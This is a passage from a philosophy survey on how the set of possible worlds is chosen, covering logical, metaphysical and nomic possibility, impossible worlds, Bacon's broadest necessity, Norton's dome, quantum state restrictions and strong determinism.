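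David Chalmers and Frank Jackson deny that such cases call for two sets of worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that there is one set, whose members can be described in two ways. Suppose that in some world the yellow metal that people mine and make into rings has 78 protons. If that world turns out to be the actual one, then gold has atomic number 78. But if we hold fixed that our own gold has 79 protons and treat that world as a way things could have been, then people there make rings from something other than gold. The world is possible under both descriptions, which differ only in whether its metal counts as gold.

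This works well for gold, because people first fixed what the word refers to by something other than atomic number, such as the metal's look and use. Mathematical cases are harder to explain this way. The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Many philosophers hold that it is necessarily true or necessarily false, and that reasoning alone may never settle which. Ambiguity in how a name got its reference doesn't seem to explain that. Chalmers replies that such cases aren't genuine, since ideal reasoning might settle the question, or there might be no fact to settle.

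### Which logic?

The set of logically possible worlds also depends on which logic we choose. Standard first-order logic assumes that every name refers to something, so it proves that something is identical to Zeus, which makes "Zeus does not exist" inconsistent. *Free* logics drop that assumption, so the sentence is consistent in them.

Weakening the logic adds worlds, because a logic that proves less also excludes less. *Intuitionistic* logic, which ties truth to proof, has no general law that each statement or its negation is true, so "Not everything is either F or not F" is consistent in it, although it is a contradiction in classical logic. In a *paraconsistent* logic, a contradiction doesn't entail every other statement, so a description of a world can contain both P and not-P without entailing everything.

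### Counting everything, and what it costs

The best reason to include every logically possible world is that whatever is necessary over the widest set is necessary over every smaller one, so nobody can overturn it by mentioning another world. Lewis's sceptic, who made a man withdraw "I can't be wrong about that", could not have made him withdraw "if it's a cat, it's a cat".

Including every logically possible world also seems to avoid an arbitrary boundary. If we include only worlds with our laws of nature, or only worlds similar to ours, we must say what a law is or how similar the worlds must be. But even the widest set requires us to choose a logic and decide whether meanings and essences restrict which worlds are possible.

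If the set contains every logically possible world, judgments of possibility and necessity give us very little information. Suppose an engineer asks whether a footbridge can carry two hundred people. The set includes worlds where the bridge holds them and worlds where it collapses under one person. The same is true of every rival design, so the answer doesn't help the engineer choose between them. Similarly, a machine that runs for ever without fuel is logically possible, so a physicist who says that it can't exist is making a claim about a smaller set of worlds.

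Some empiricists would also object to treating consistency as enough for possibility. Norton, in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, defines the possible as what our evidence positively allows and the necessary as what it compels. He keeps logical possibility as a separate notion, but accepts metaphysical possibility and possibility under the laws of nature only so far as they fall within the empirical kind. Under his definitions, "possible" is no longer equivalent to "not necessarily not". If no evidence bears on P, then P isn't possible in his sense, but not-P isn't necessary either. No set of worlds gives this result, and Norton accepts that his notions don't fit the standard semantics. His definition of possibility may be too restrictive for practical purposes, since an engineer often has to plan for a failure precisely because no evidence bears on it.

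The widest set suits proofs in logic better than claims about bridges, but its defender can write the restriction into the sentence as a condition. It may be necessary over all logically possible worlds that if the steel has a certain strength and certain laws hold, the bridge stands. This is the standard account of relative necessity, and it covers everything the engineer can state. However, it is open to Hale and Leech's objection that most people can't state the laws.

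### Is metaphysical necessity the broadest?

There may be no widest set of worlds, even for purposes where it would be the right one to use. Many philosophers think there is one and that it contains exactly the metaphysically possible worlds. Kripke called metaphysical necessity "necessity in the highest degree", and Timothy Williamson calls metaphysical possibility the "maximal objective modality".

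The word "objective" excludes possibilities that depend on what people know, believe or ought to do. Williamson adds that objective possibility doesn't depend on how we present things to ourselves. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for Venus, as seen in the evening and in the morning. A person can wonder whether Hesperus is Phosphorus, but there is only one planet, and it couldn't objectively be distinct from itself. On this view, many supposed possibilities beyond the metaphysical ones seem possible only because our descriptions are incomplete.

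Clarke-Doane (2019), in *Metaphysical and absolute possibility*, argues that the claim that metaphysical possibility is the broadest kind is either a matter of terminology or "an article of faith". He points to notions of logical possibility on which you could have had different parents and there could have been finitely many prime numbers, though neither is metaphysically possible on the usual view. These notions are not defined in terms of knowledge or duty, and they obey all the principles of S5, including the principle that whatever is necessary is true.

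He argues that requiring true identities to be necessary doesn't help. Adding that requirement to the logic excludes worlds where Hesperus isn't Phosphorus, but not worlds where you have different parents. He also doubts Kripke's argument for the requirement. If rigidity means only that "Hesperus" picks out Hesperus in every world and "Phosphorus" picks out Phosphorus, it remains open whether they are the same object in every world. If it means that the two names must pick out the same object, the argument is circular.

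Another defence ties real possibility to a theory of what possibility is, such as Lewis's theory that other worlds are concrete places. But then only people who accept that theory can say that metaphysical possibility is the broadest kind. Others could use the theory as a definition without accepting it, but Clarke-Doane replies that someone else could write a rival theory that includes a world with only finitely many primes, and use it to define a rival "absolute" possibility.

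Williamson's side can answer that consistency is a property of sentences. In a formal logic, "is a child of" is a placeholder for any relation, so the consistency of "you are not a child of your actual mother" shows only that some relation can fail to hold between some two things, and nothing about you or her. This is a good reply if logical possibility is just consistency. But by "logically possible" Clarke-Doane means that things might, logically, have been so, and he doesn't think anyone has shown that this "might" is less genuine than the metaphysical one. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether "logically possible" describes the world or only our sentences.

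Roberts (2019), in *Investigating Necessity*, gives the other side a different argument. Even people who distrust metaphysics usually accept physical necessity. Roberts argues that the logic of such familiar necessities shows them to be restrictions of a broader one, which fills the role philosophers assign to metaphysical necessity. But he doubts that a single notion can be both the broadest objective necessity and the source of most claims about essence. He thinks those claims make necessity indeterminate, which counts against its being the broadest. His argument therefore leaves open whether gold's atomic number is necessary in the broadest sense.

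### A proof that there is a broadest necessity

Bacon (2017), in *The Broadest Necessity*, doesn't start from a favourite candidate. He defines what it would take to be the broadest necessity and proves that something meets the definition. The proof concerns operators, which turn one proposition into another, as "necessarily", "always" and "Jess said that" do. Let ⊤ be the tautology, the proposition that "if A then A" expresses. Bacon assumes that provably equivalent sentences express the same proposition, so there is only one tautology. His definitions are these:

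- An operator □ is a *weak necessity* if it applies to ⊤, that is, if □⊤ is true. "Jess said that" qualifies if Jess happened to say a tautology.
- □ is a *necessity* if every weak necessity applies to □⊤. This excludes operators that apply to ⊤ only by accident.
- □₁ is *at least as broad as* □₂ if □₃(□₁P → □₂P) holds for every proposition P and every necessity □₃.

Now let LA mean that every weak necessity applies to A. "Being identical to ⊤" is itself a weak necessity, so if LA is true, A is identical to ⊤. The proof that L is at least as broad as any necessity □ then takes three steps:

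1. By the definition of L, if □⊤ is true, then LA implies □A. Logic alone proves this conditional, so it is identical to ⊤.
2. Because □ is a necessity, every weak necessity applies to □⊤, so □⊤ is identical to ⊤ as well.
3. Putting ⊤ for □⊤ in the conditional from step 1 gives "if ⊤, then LA implies □A". That is the same proposition as "LA implies □A", which is therefore identical to ⊤, so every necessity applies to it.

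L is also a necessity itself. L⊤ is provable and so identical to ⊤, and every weak necessity applies to it.

Bacon argues that metaphysical necessity is not this broadest necessity. Suppose Harry has exactly 5,000 hairs and is a borderline case of baldness. If the number of hairs settles whether someone is bald, then either "if Harry has 5,000 hairs, he is bald" or "if Harry has 5,000 hairs, he is not bald" is metaphysically necessary. But neither is determinately true, because Harry is a borderline case. "Determinately" counts as a necessity under Bacon's definition, so anything necessary in the broadest sense would have to be determinately true. Williamson's supporters can reply that "determinately" isn't an objective necessity, since it may concern our words for baldness more than Harry himself. So Bacon may be asking about every operator that behaves like a necessity, and Williamson about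 a narrower family.

Not everyone accepts that a broadest necessity exists. Agustín Rayo has defended the view that every necessity has a broader one. Dorothy Edgington has argued that metaphysical necessity and knowability without experience are both maximal, with neither broader than the other. Bacon's proof rules out both views if one grants the assumption about provably equivalent sentences. Someone who thinks that "A and B" and "B and A" express different propositions will reject that assumption. Without it, the definitions may give different results for different tautologies. The proof also does little to identify which propositions are broadly necessary. Whether it is broadly necessary that gold has atomic number 79 depends on whether "if gold exists, it has atomic number 79" expresses the same proposition as "if A then A", and logic doesn't settle that.

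A broadest necessity also does not guarantee a widest set of worlds. L obeys S4, but Bacon doubts that it obeys S5. In a later paper, Bacon (2022) considers views on which it is contingent how many sets of certain kinds there are, as it would be if the continuum hypothesis were contingent. He shows that on these views the broadest necessity does not obey S5, and what is possible in the broadest sense does not always match what is true in some possible world.

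David Kaplan's paradox, which Roberts also discusses, raises a more basic difficulty. If propositions are sets of worlds, then n worlds give 2ⁿ propositions. Suppose that each proposition could have been the only one that a certain person was thinking at noon. Then each proposition needs a different world in which the person is thinking only that proposition, so there must be at least 2ⁿ worlds. But 2ⁿ is always greater than n, even when n is infinite, so no set contains all the worlds. One reply is to deny that every proposition could be somebody's only thought, which is plausible, since most sets of worlds have no pattern that a mind could grasp. Roberts develops a more radical response to paradoxes of this family, on which there could always be more possibilities than those already collected, just as some theories hold that there could always be more sets.

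### Does the set depend on which world is actual?

The views so far treat the metaphysically possible worlds as one fixed set. In *Relativized Metaphysical Modality*, Murray and Wilson (2012) argue that what is metaphysically possible depends on which world is actual. In their main example, they suppose that a wooden table could have come from slightly different matter but not from very different matter. What counts as slightly different depends on the matter the table actually came from. If the table had in fact come from a neighbouring piece of wood, it could have come from some pieces that are now too different. No single set of possible worlds is therefore correct for both origins.

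Nathan Salmon used such a table to argue that accessibility isn't transitive. Murray and Wilson accept his judgements about the table but keep principle 4 by drawing a distinction like the one Chalmers and Jackson apply to gold. We can take the table's real origin as given and ask what else could have happened, or we can suppose that its origin was in fact different. As long as we take one world as actual, we evaluate every nested claim over the same set of worlds, so anything possibly possible is also possible. The extra pieces of wood become possible origins for the table only if we take a different world as actual.

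Hellie, Murray and Wilson (2018), in *Relativized metaphysical modality*, reject the assumption that whatever is possible *in light of* a possibility is thereby *possibly possible*. This lets them hold that possibilities depend on contingent facts and still keep the simple logic S5, which many philosophers take to be the logic of metaphysical necessity.

Someone who wants a single widest set might pool all the relative ones, and the pool exists if they do. A proposition true throughout the pool would be necessary no matter which world was actual, which sounds broader than any necessity Murray and Wilson describe. But for almost any piece of wood, the pool contains a world where the table comes from it, so facts about the table's origin are no longer necessary. The pool therefore can't be what people have in mind when they say that this table couldn't have come from other wood. For claims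 made in our own world, Murray and Wilson's view gives the same results as a fixed set. The two differ only over suppositions about which world is ours.

### Impossible worlds

Some philosophers want to add worlds that aren't possible in any of these senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) distinguishes several kinds. Some break no law of logic, such as a world where gold has 78 protons, which is impossible if Kripke is right about gold. Others break the laws of classical logic or contain contradictions.

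One motive for including impossible worlds is to distinguish sentences that are true in the same possible worlds and would otherwise express the same proposition. This problem arises for impossibilities as well as for the truths of arithmetic. Neither "Some swans are blue and not blue" nor "Fermat's Last Theorem is false" is true in any possible world, so without impossible worlds they have the same content. If one impossible world contains such swans and Fermat's theorem fails in a different one, the two sentences correspond to different sets of worlds. A theory of belief can use this difference, since people have doubted the theorem without doubting anything about swans.

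The other motive comes from counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would be true if something false were true. On the standard semantics, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the A-worlds closest to ours. If A is impossible, there are no A-worlds, so the conditional is true whatever B is. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would have been amazed" seems true, and "if Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would not have been amazed" seems false, but the standard semantics makes both true.

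Similar conditionals occur in mathematics and decision theory. Hartry Field pointed out that if the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, were false, infinite sizes would not all fall into a single order. Mathematicians reason this way about axioms that, on a common view, are necessarily true. Decision theorists also need to reason from suppositions that may prove impossible.

Impossible worlds break closure under logical consequence, the rule that whatever follows from truths at a world is also true there. In an impossible world, P and "if P then Q" may be true while Q is not. If the admissible set includes such a world, P and "if P then Q" can both be necessary when Q isn't. The usual algebra of propositions fails too. "Not P" can no longer be the set of worlds outside P, because some worlds belong to both P and "not P".

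It seems better to keep impossible worlds out of the set that defines "must" and "can", and to use them only for belief and counterfactuals, since otherwise contradictions would become possible. But they still cause a problem for counterfactuals. Normally, if B is true in every possible world where A is true, then B would be true if A were. With impossible worlds this can fail, because the closest world where A is true may be an impossible one where B is false. Daniel Nolan's remedy is to rank every possible world closer to ours than any impossible world, so that the usual principles fail only when A is impossible. Williamson regards even those failures as a reason to keep the standard view, on which every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivially true.

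Defenders of impossible worlds also disagree about how far these worlds may depart from logic. Graham Priest holds that for any two different sentences A and B, some world makes A true and B not. For example, some world makes "P and Q" true but not "P". The worlds that depart furthest, called *open* worlds, obey no rule of inference except the trivial one from A to A. Most theorists keep that rule, because a world that broke it would both represent and not represent the same thing, and would itself be a contradictory object. With open worlds, any two different sentences can express different propositions. That solves the problem about swans and Fermat's theorem, but the model then gives little help in deciding which sentences mean the same, because it distinguishes propositions as finely as the sentences that express them.

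## Should the set contain only worlds that obey the laws of nature?

An engineer who asks what a footbridge can carry doesn't need to consider worlds where people weigh nothing or worlds that contain contradictions. The obvious way to exclude them is to admit only worlds that obey the laws of nature. A proposition is *nomically possible* (from the Greek *nomos*, "law") if it is true in at least one such world, and *nomically necessary* if it is true in all of them. Many philosophers say "physically possible" instead. Gyenis notes in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) that some of them keep "nomic" for a broader notion that also covers the laws of sciences such as chemistry.

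### Obeying our laws and sharing them

A world *obeys* our laws if they are all true there, and *shares* our laws if it has exactly the same laws.

This example uses four worlds and two possible laws. The speed limit is that nothing travels faster than light, and the heat limit is that nothing gets hotter than a billion degrees.

| World | Its laws | Speed limit true there? | Heat limit true there? |
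|---|---|---|---|
| a | speed limit | yes | no |
| b | heat limit | yes, by accident | yes |
| c | heat limit | no | yes |
| d | both | yes | yes |

The admissible sets are then these:

| Starting world | Worlds that obey its laws | Worlds that share its laws |
|---|---|---|
| a | a, b, d | a |
| b | b, c, d | b, c |
| c | b, c, d | b, c |
| d | b, d | d |

As in the golf-ball example, obeying isn't symmetric, since b obeys the law of a, but a breaks the law of b. It isn't transitive either, since c obeys the law of b and b obeys the law of a, but c breaks the law of a. So at a, it is possibly possible for something to travel faster than light, but it isn't possible.

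Sharing laws is a symmetric and transitive relation, and it sorts the worlds into the groups {a}, {b, c} and {d}. It is symmetric only because the two worlds must have exactly the same laws. Leech (2015), in *The Varieties of (Relative) Modality*, considers a looser definition, on which the laws of the starting world must also be laws in the other world, which may have further laws too. World d is then accessible from a, but a isn't accessible from d, because the heat limit is a law at d but not at a.

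Whether the set includes every world that obeys our laws or only those that share them affects whether there could have been nothing at all. According to Gyenis, every physical theory that people have considered fundamental since the seventeenth century has solutions that describe a world without matter. An empty world obeys our laws, since nothing in it breaks them. Whether it shares them depends on what laws are. David Lewis and other *Humeans* think that laws are efficient summaries of what happens, and in an empty world there is nothing to summarise. If our laws are not laws there, and the set includes only worlds that share them, then it is nomically necessary that something exists, which is a strange conclusion to draw from physics. Other philosophers think that laws govern what happens. *Laws of Physics* (Chen 2023) treats them as basic facts about a world, and an empty world could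 have such facts too.

Philosophers of physics usually ask only whether a world obeys the laws. That seems the better test for claims about what could happen, provided nobody relies on S5 for nested claims.

### What is still possible at a given time

Many lawful worlds have a past quite unlike ours. Someone who asks at noon whether an atom can survive until midnight wants to hold the past fixed as well as the laws. List and Pivato (2015), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, define possibility and necessity in a way that holds both fixed. A *history* assigns a state of the system to each time, so it serves as a possible world. At time t, the histories accessible from a history h are the lawful ones that match h up to and including t. An event is possible at t if it occurs in at least one of these histories, and necessary if it occurs in all of them.

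Suppose an atom is intact (I) at time 0. At each of three later steps, an intact atom may stay intact or decay, and a decayed atom (D) stays decayed. The four lawful histories are IIII, IIID, IIDD and IDDD. Let IIDD be the actual one.

| Time | Lawful histories that match IIDD so far | "The atom is intact at time 3" | "The atom has decayed by time 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | IIII, IIID, IIDD, IDDD | possible | possible, not necessary |
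| 1 | IIII, IIID, IIDD | possible | possible, not necessary |
| 2 | IIDD | impossible | necessary |
| 3 | IIDD | impossible | necessary |

As time passes, histories drop out of the set and never come back, so fewer things are possible and more are necessary. At any one time, though, the relation that holds between histories when they match up to that time is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so the logic is S5.

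In List and Pivato's sense, a system is *deterministic* if every initial stretch of a lawful history has only one lawful continuation. The atom isn't deterministic, because II can continue in three ways. Suppose instead that each atom contains a timer and decays when the timer reaches zero. If the state is the number of steps left, the lawful histories are 3210, 2100, 1000 and 0000. An atom that starts at 2 decays at time 2, just as before. But 2100 is the only lawful history that starts with 2, so the set has only one member at time 0, and decay by time 3 is already necessary then.

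The same reasoning applies to any deterministic system. Only the actual history obeys the laws and matches the actual past, so whatever will happen is necessary. This is fatalistic necessity again, and it comes from fixing both the past and the laws. If we fix only the laws, the history 3210 is admissible too, and the atom could have lasted longer. Anyone choosing between options in a deterministic world therefore has to decide what to hold fixed.

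The timers also show that determinism can hold in only one direction. The histories 2100 and 1000 are in the same state at time 2 although they began differently, so the state at time 2 doesn't determine the earlier ones. Under Chen's stricter definition, a theory is deterministic if any two of its lawful worlds that agree at one time agree at all times. The timers meet this standard if they keep counting below zero after the decay, so that 2100 becomes 2, 1, 0, −1, because different histories are then never in the same state at the same time.

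List and Pivato let us hold fixed the state at any set of times. If we fix only the original atom's final state, as decayed, three of the four histories remain, and the time of decay is left open. If we fix nothing, every lawful history is admissible, and possibility is again nomic possibility.

Even with the past fixed, the set can be very wide. Gyenis imagines someone whose partner is asleep in bed. On indeterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics, there is an extremely small probability that the partner will be levitating above the bed two seconds later. Because the definition doesn't weigh histories by their probability, levitation counts as possible. Physicists often call such events impossible, which suggests that they have a smaller set in mind.

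### Could the laws have been different?

If our laws are true in every metaphysically possible world, admitting only worlds that obey them excludes nothing. *Necessitarians* think the laws are true in every such world, at least in a conditional form such as "anything with mass attracts other masses in this way". *Contingentists* think the laws could have been different. *Are Fundamental Laws Necessary or Contingent?* explains that people who reject the Humean view disagree among themselves about whether the necessity of laws is metaphysical or weaker.

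Kit Fine argued for contingentism in 2002 using the example of one billiard ball hitting another. In ordinary circumstances the second ball must move, by natural necessity. But we can conceive of it staying still, so Fine infers that this is metaphysically possible. Taillard (2023), in *It is conceivable, and hence metaphysically possible*, objects that the same reasoning would make impossible things possible. Nothing could be both red and green all over, but we can conceive of a mad scientist altering someone's brain so that the person conceives of such a thing. If whatever is conceivable is possible, that person is possible, so the red and green thing is possibly conceivable. Slightly extending the principle, so that whatever is possibly conceivable is possible, makes the thing itself possible. Fine could insist that only conceiving without error counts, but he would then have to show that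 the billiard-ball case involves no error.

Necessitarians can also reply that we have misdescribed what we conceive. The objects in the imagined world have a property similar to mass, which philosophers call *schmass*, that obeys slightly different laws. Schmass wouldn't be mass, just as a yellow metal with 78 protons wouldn't be gold. Fine answers that the absence of schmass is a law of our world, so we have still conceived of a world that breaks one of our laws.

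By this stage the two sides may agree about which worlds are possible and disagree only about how to describe them. A law about anything with mass is true in a world that has schmass instead, because nothing there has mass. So if obeying such conditional laws were enough, the engineer's set would include worlds where bridges and people have schmass and behave quite differently. Chen's definition of a lawful world excludes these worlds by requiring a world both to obey a theory's laws and to contain only the kinds of objects and properties that the theory's fundamental laws mention. Restricting the set to lawful worlds therefore excludes some metaphysically possible worlds even if necessitarians are right about mass.

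One argument for necessitarianism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Sydney Shoemaker, starts from causal powers. If having mass consists partly in having the power to attract other masses, nothing could have mass without that power. Causal laws describe the powers that properties give to things, so they hold wherever those properties exist. Shoemaker supported the first step by arguing that we learn about an object's properties only through its effects on us. If a property could have had different powers, he argued, we couldn't learn from its effects all that we take ourselves to know about it. A contingentist can reply that we can learn the temperature from a thermometer as long as heat and mercury are reliably linked in our world, even if they aren't linked in every possible one. The argument also covers only causal laws, and it would take further work to show that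 all laws are causal.

Other necessitarians point out that the laws would still have held if things had been different. If there had been more objects, for example, it would still have been true that nothing travels faster than light. By contrast, it may be true that no emerald has ever decorated a royal crown, but that would have been false if some ruler had had different tastes. On the standard semantics, a claim would have been true under a supposition if it is true in the closest worlds where the supposition holds. Contingentists think some possible worlds break our laws, so they have to explain why those worlds aren't among the closest. They seem able to say only that, by our rules for measuring closeness, lawful worlds count as closer. But those rules are conventions, and the robustness of laws doesn't seem to be a matter of convention. Necessitarians can say simply that the laws are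 true in the closest worlds because they are true in all possible worlds.

Contingentists reply that there is a good reason for the convention. Laws describe pervasive patterns, and their truth doesn't depend on particular events as the truth about emeralds does. Marc Lange argued in 1999 that the robustness of laws differs from that of accidents in kind, not just in degree. He calls this special robustness *stability*. In his 2005 version, a set of truths is stable if it contains all its logical consequences and each member would still have been true under any supposition consistent with the whole set. On this view, the laws and their consequences form a stable set. Adding the truth about emeralds makes the set unstable, because it is consistent with everything in the set that some ruler loved emeralds, yet if one had, a crown might well have had an emerald. Stability separates laws from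 accidents without making laws metaphysically necessary. But its definition uses counterfactuals, so it doesn't explain why those counterfactuals are true.

The necessitarian explanation isn't complete either. If there had been another planet, the sun would have attracted it. But in some possible worlds the extra planet has schmass, and there too every conditional law about mass is true. Necessitarians have to say that those worlds are further from ours, so they also depend on a measure of closeness. The argument from robustness therefore gives them less of an advantage than it first appears to. (Lewis questioned its starting point as well, since he allowed small violations of our laws in the closest worlds.)

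### Why are the laws themselves necessary?

Suppose contingentists are right, and nomic necessity is a kind of its own. The standard account of relative necessity defines nomic necessity as following from the laws. Fine objects that this can't be the whole explanation. If the laws entail that a bridge will collapse under a certain load, then the collapse is necessary because the laws are. But why are the laws necessary? As Schwarz puts the point in *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, the answer can hardly be that "F = ma" entails "F = ma".

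Leech begins the defence by distinguishing two uses of the definition. One is only to say that nomic necessity is relative, meaning that in some broader sense the laws could have been false. This use leaves open what makes the laws necessary, so Fine's objection doesn't apply to it.

A more ambitious use is to claim that nomic necessity is just following from the laws. Someone who claims this can't also define laws by their nomic necessity, but Leech points out that laws can be defined in other ways, for example as part of the best systematic summary of nature. On this view, the laws are necessary because they follow from themselves. Leech denies that this makes their necessity trivial, because the laws are important and a necessity defined by them takes on that importance. The view must reject the idea that the laws' necessity is any more special than that.

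Schwarz thinks Fine's question is fair but has a similar answer. "F = ma" supports counterfactuals because it is a law, and a theory of laws should explain what makes it one. There is then no further question about why laws are nomically necessary. If there were, it would make sense to ask whether the laws might be nomically contingent and mere accidents nomically necessary, which Schwarz finds crazy.

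This answer depends on the theory of laws, and Lewis's theory may not support it. For Lewis, a statement is a law because of the pattern of particular events, and that pattern is contingent. *Why Contingent Facts Cannot Necessities Make* (2013) argues that a contingent fact can't make a truth necessary, and considers what this means for Lewis's account. A defender of Lewis could reply that a "nomically necessary" truth is just one that holds in every world of a particular set, and that contingent facts can pick out a set. This reply is consistent, but it concedes to Fine that the laws have no special force of their own.

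Fine also offers an example in which natural necessity seems to vary while the kinds of things in the world stay the same. One world contains mass and obeys Newton's inverse-square law, and another contains schmass and obeys an inverse-cube law. Neither law requires anything to exist, so each law allows an empty world. Fine claims that schmass is impossible in the empty world that goes with Newton's law but possible in the one that goes with the inverse-cube law. Yet the two worlds don't differ in the kinds of things they contain, since both are empty.

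Leech replies that a single empty world is enough. It obeys both laws, and it plausibly has no laws, so every world obeys its laws. Schmass is therefore possible there, although it was impossible in the Newtonian world. This is another case in which obeying isn't transitive. If we admit only worlds that share the laws, the empty world isn't accessible from either starting point. Fine needs both the necessities and the possibilities of a world to carry over to the empty one, but neither definition makes both carry over.

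Someone who shares Chen's view of laws can still hold that there are two empty worlds with different laws. Fine's example would then count against defining natural necessity by the kinds of things a world contains, but not against defining it by the laws, because the two worlds differ in their laws.

### Which worlds does a theory allow?

Nobody yet knows all the laws of nature, so philosophers of physics usually ask what would be possible if a particular theory were true. They can't require worlds to obey all our best theories because, as Gyenis points out, general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics contradict each other. Even a single theory can leave it unclear which worlds belong in the set, because its equations may have solutions that many people hesitate to call possible.

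In 1949 Kurt Gödel found a solution to Einstein's equation, the central law of general relativity, that describes a universe that rotates but doesn't expand. Some paths through its spacetime lead back to where and when they began, so a traveller could return to her own past. If satisfying Einstein's equation is enough for a universe to obey the laws of nature, such time travel is nomically possible. But Lu (2026) argues in *Unbounded Operators, Physicality, and Modality in Quantum Theories* that the laws of nature may include principles that are missing from the mathematics of a theory. If one of these principles forbids large-scale causal loops, Gödel's universe doesn't obey the laws.

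A simpler case arises in Newton's mechanics. John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a dome. He chose the dome's shape so that the ball's distance r from the top, measured along the surface, satisfies the equation r″ = √r in suitable units, where r″ is the ball's acceleration. In one solution, r = 0 at all times and the ball stays at the top. But for any time T, there is another solution in which the ball rests until T and then rolls away with r = (t − T)⁴/144. Both r″ and √r then equal (t − T)²/12, as the equation requires. The ball can therefore start rolling at any moment without anything to set it off.

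If worlds with such domes are lawful, Newton's mechanics isn't deterministic. We can exclude them by requiring forces to satisfy the *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how abruptly a force may change with position. The force on the dome violates it at the top, where the slope of √r is infinite. But if our only reason for the requirement is that it restores determinism, then "Newtonian mechanics is deterministic" is true only because we excluded the worlds that would make it false, and we learn nothing more about the theory from it.

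Gyenis thinks the common objection that the dome is an unrealistic idealisation is beside the point, because the question was what would be possible if Newton's theory were true, and physicists use the same idealisations successfully elsewhere. Gyenis prefers to judge such cases by Norton's own standard, on which a possibility needs positive support from evidence. Neither the dome nor Gödel's universe has that support. This standard gives results closer to what physicists tend to say, but accepting it means giving up the idea that everything the laws allow is possible.

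The problem arises in quantum mechanics for the states of a single particle. The textbook theory represents a state by a wave function ψ, where |ψ(x)|² is the probability density for finding the particle at position x. Suppose this density is 1/(π(1 + x²)). Every measurement gives a finite position, but the average over more and more measurements never converges, because occasional results are distant enough to shift it. Carcassi, Calderón and Aidala argued in 2025 that states without well-behaved averages are unphysical. They suggested admitting only wave functions in a *Schwartz space*. These functions fall off so quickly at large distances that x, x² and all higher powers have finite averages.

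Lu defends the excluded states. Physicists observe individual positions, which are always finite, and calculate the average from them. The proposed boundary also seems arbitrary. Anyone who measures x also measures eˣ, but a state in the Schwartz space can have a finite average for x and an infinite one for eˣ. We can't require finite averages for every quantity either, because no state has them. Finally, a particle that starts in a Schwartz state may leave the Schwartz space under the electrical force of a point charge, so a lawful state could later become an unlawful one. Carcassi replies that point charges are themselves idealisations, but Lu notes that electrons, as far as anyone knows, have no internal structure.

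### Layers of physical possibility

Lu distinguishes several ways of choosing the set. The *maximal* set contains every state that the mathematics of the theory allows, and the *minimal* set contains only the actual world. An *intermediate* set contains the states that satisfy some further restriction, such as the Lipschitz condition or a ban on causal loops. The actual world must belong to every such set, so observations can refute a proposed restriction.

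Lu favours the maximal set for quantum mechanics but doesn't regard all its members as equally possible. Each intermediate set is a *layer*, and the more layers a world belongs to, the more physically possible it is. For example, if the actual state has a finite average position, states without one are possible to a lower degree. Two layers can overlap without either containing the other, so the layers don't put all worlds in a single order.

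This avoids having to pick one layer as the boundary, but we still have to decide which restrictions produce layers. Suppose that any set containing the actual world is a layer. Then for any two other worlds u and v, one layer contains just the actual world and u, and another contains just the actual world and v. Neither u nor v belongs to every layer that the other belongs to, so we can't rank them. In quantum mechanics, Lu makes a narrower choice and builds layers only from conditions on measurable quantities. But Lu says that none of these conditions is privileged, so it is unclear how to compare a world that meets one condition with a world that meets another.

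The layers have a clearer use in quantum field theory, where physicists don't agree on a maximal set. A set of states built around one vacuum state can leave out another vacuum that physicists need for a different problem. Laura Ruetsche concludes that the range of possible states depends partly on the problem at hand. Lu makes it depend on the actual state instead. Each state has a family of related states, called its *folium*. The folia of any two *pure* states, the most fully specified ones, either are identical or have no states in common. These folia therefore behave like groups of worlds that share their laws, with an admissible set for each group.

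### Only one lawful world

The set also depends on which truths we count as laws. Chen's candidates include the *Past Hypothesis*, which says that the universe had very low entropy (roughly, was highly ordered) at one end of time. If this is a law, the set excludes worlds without such a beginning, but if it is only a fact about how things began, those worlds remain. A law about "very low" entropy may itself be vague.

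Enough laws of this kind could leave just one world. Chen calls a theory *strongly deterministic* if its fundamental laws are compatible with exactly one possible world. Under ordinary determinism, the laws and the state at one time fix the rest of history, but different starting states still give different lawful histories, as they did for the timers. A strongly deterministic theory fixes the starting state as well. Some theories of quantum cosmology are meant to do this, including a proposal that James Hartle and Stephen Hawking published in 1983. Strong determinism doesn't require time, since it depends only on the number of lawful worlds.

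Strong determinism is the claim that the laws of nature are compatible with only one world. Lu treats it as the minimal choice of set, but anyone can choose to consider only the actual world, whatever the laws are like, while strong determinism may be false. Strong determinism is interesting only if there is some limit on what can be a law. A complete list of everything that happens is compatible with only one world, so if such a list could be a law, strong determinism would be trivially achievable. Chen expects fundamental laws to be reasonably simple, which excludes the list.

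If our world is strongly deterministic, every truth about it is nomically necessary, down to the number of coins in your pocket. Someone with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce them all from the laws alone. But then the lawful worlds would not help us evaluate "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". If I didn't strike the match, there is no lawful world in which I do, so the conditional is only vacuously true, and so is "if I had struck this match, it would have turned into a frog". To tell the two apart, we need worlds where I strike the match, even if they break our laws.

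## Should the set contain only worlds similar to the actual one?

To judge whether a match would have lit if struck, people imagine someone striking it in a world much like ours. They ignore worlds where it has been raining indoors for a week, even though such worlds may obey every law of nature. Perhaps the admissible set should therefore contain only worlds that closely resemble the actual one.

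### Everything within a fixed distance

Let d(w, v) measure how much worlds w and v differ, and let A(w) contain every world v for which d(w, v) ≤ r, where r is a chosen distance. Over this set, a proposition is possible if it could *easily* have been true, and necessary if it could not easily have been false. A climber who slips and lands on a narrow ledge could easily have died, but someone reading at home could not, even though in some lawful world a meteorite comes through the roof and kills them.

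An ordinary distance, or *metric*, meets three conditions. The distance between two worlds is zero exactly when they are the same world, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third world is never shorter than the direct route: d(w, u) ≤ d(w, v) + d(v, u). The first condition makes accessibility reflexive and the second makes it symmetric, so principles T and B hold. But accessibility isn't transitive, because two steps of length r may lead to a world as far as 2r away.

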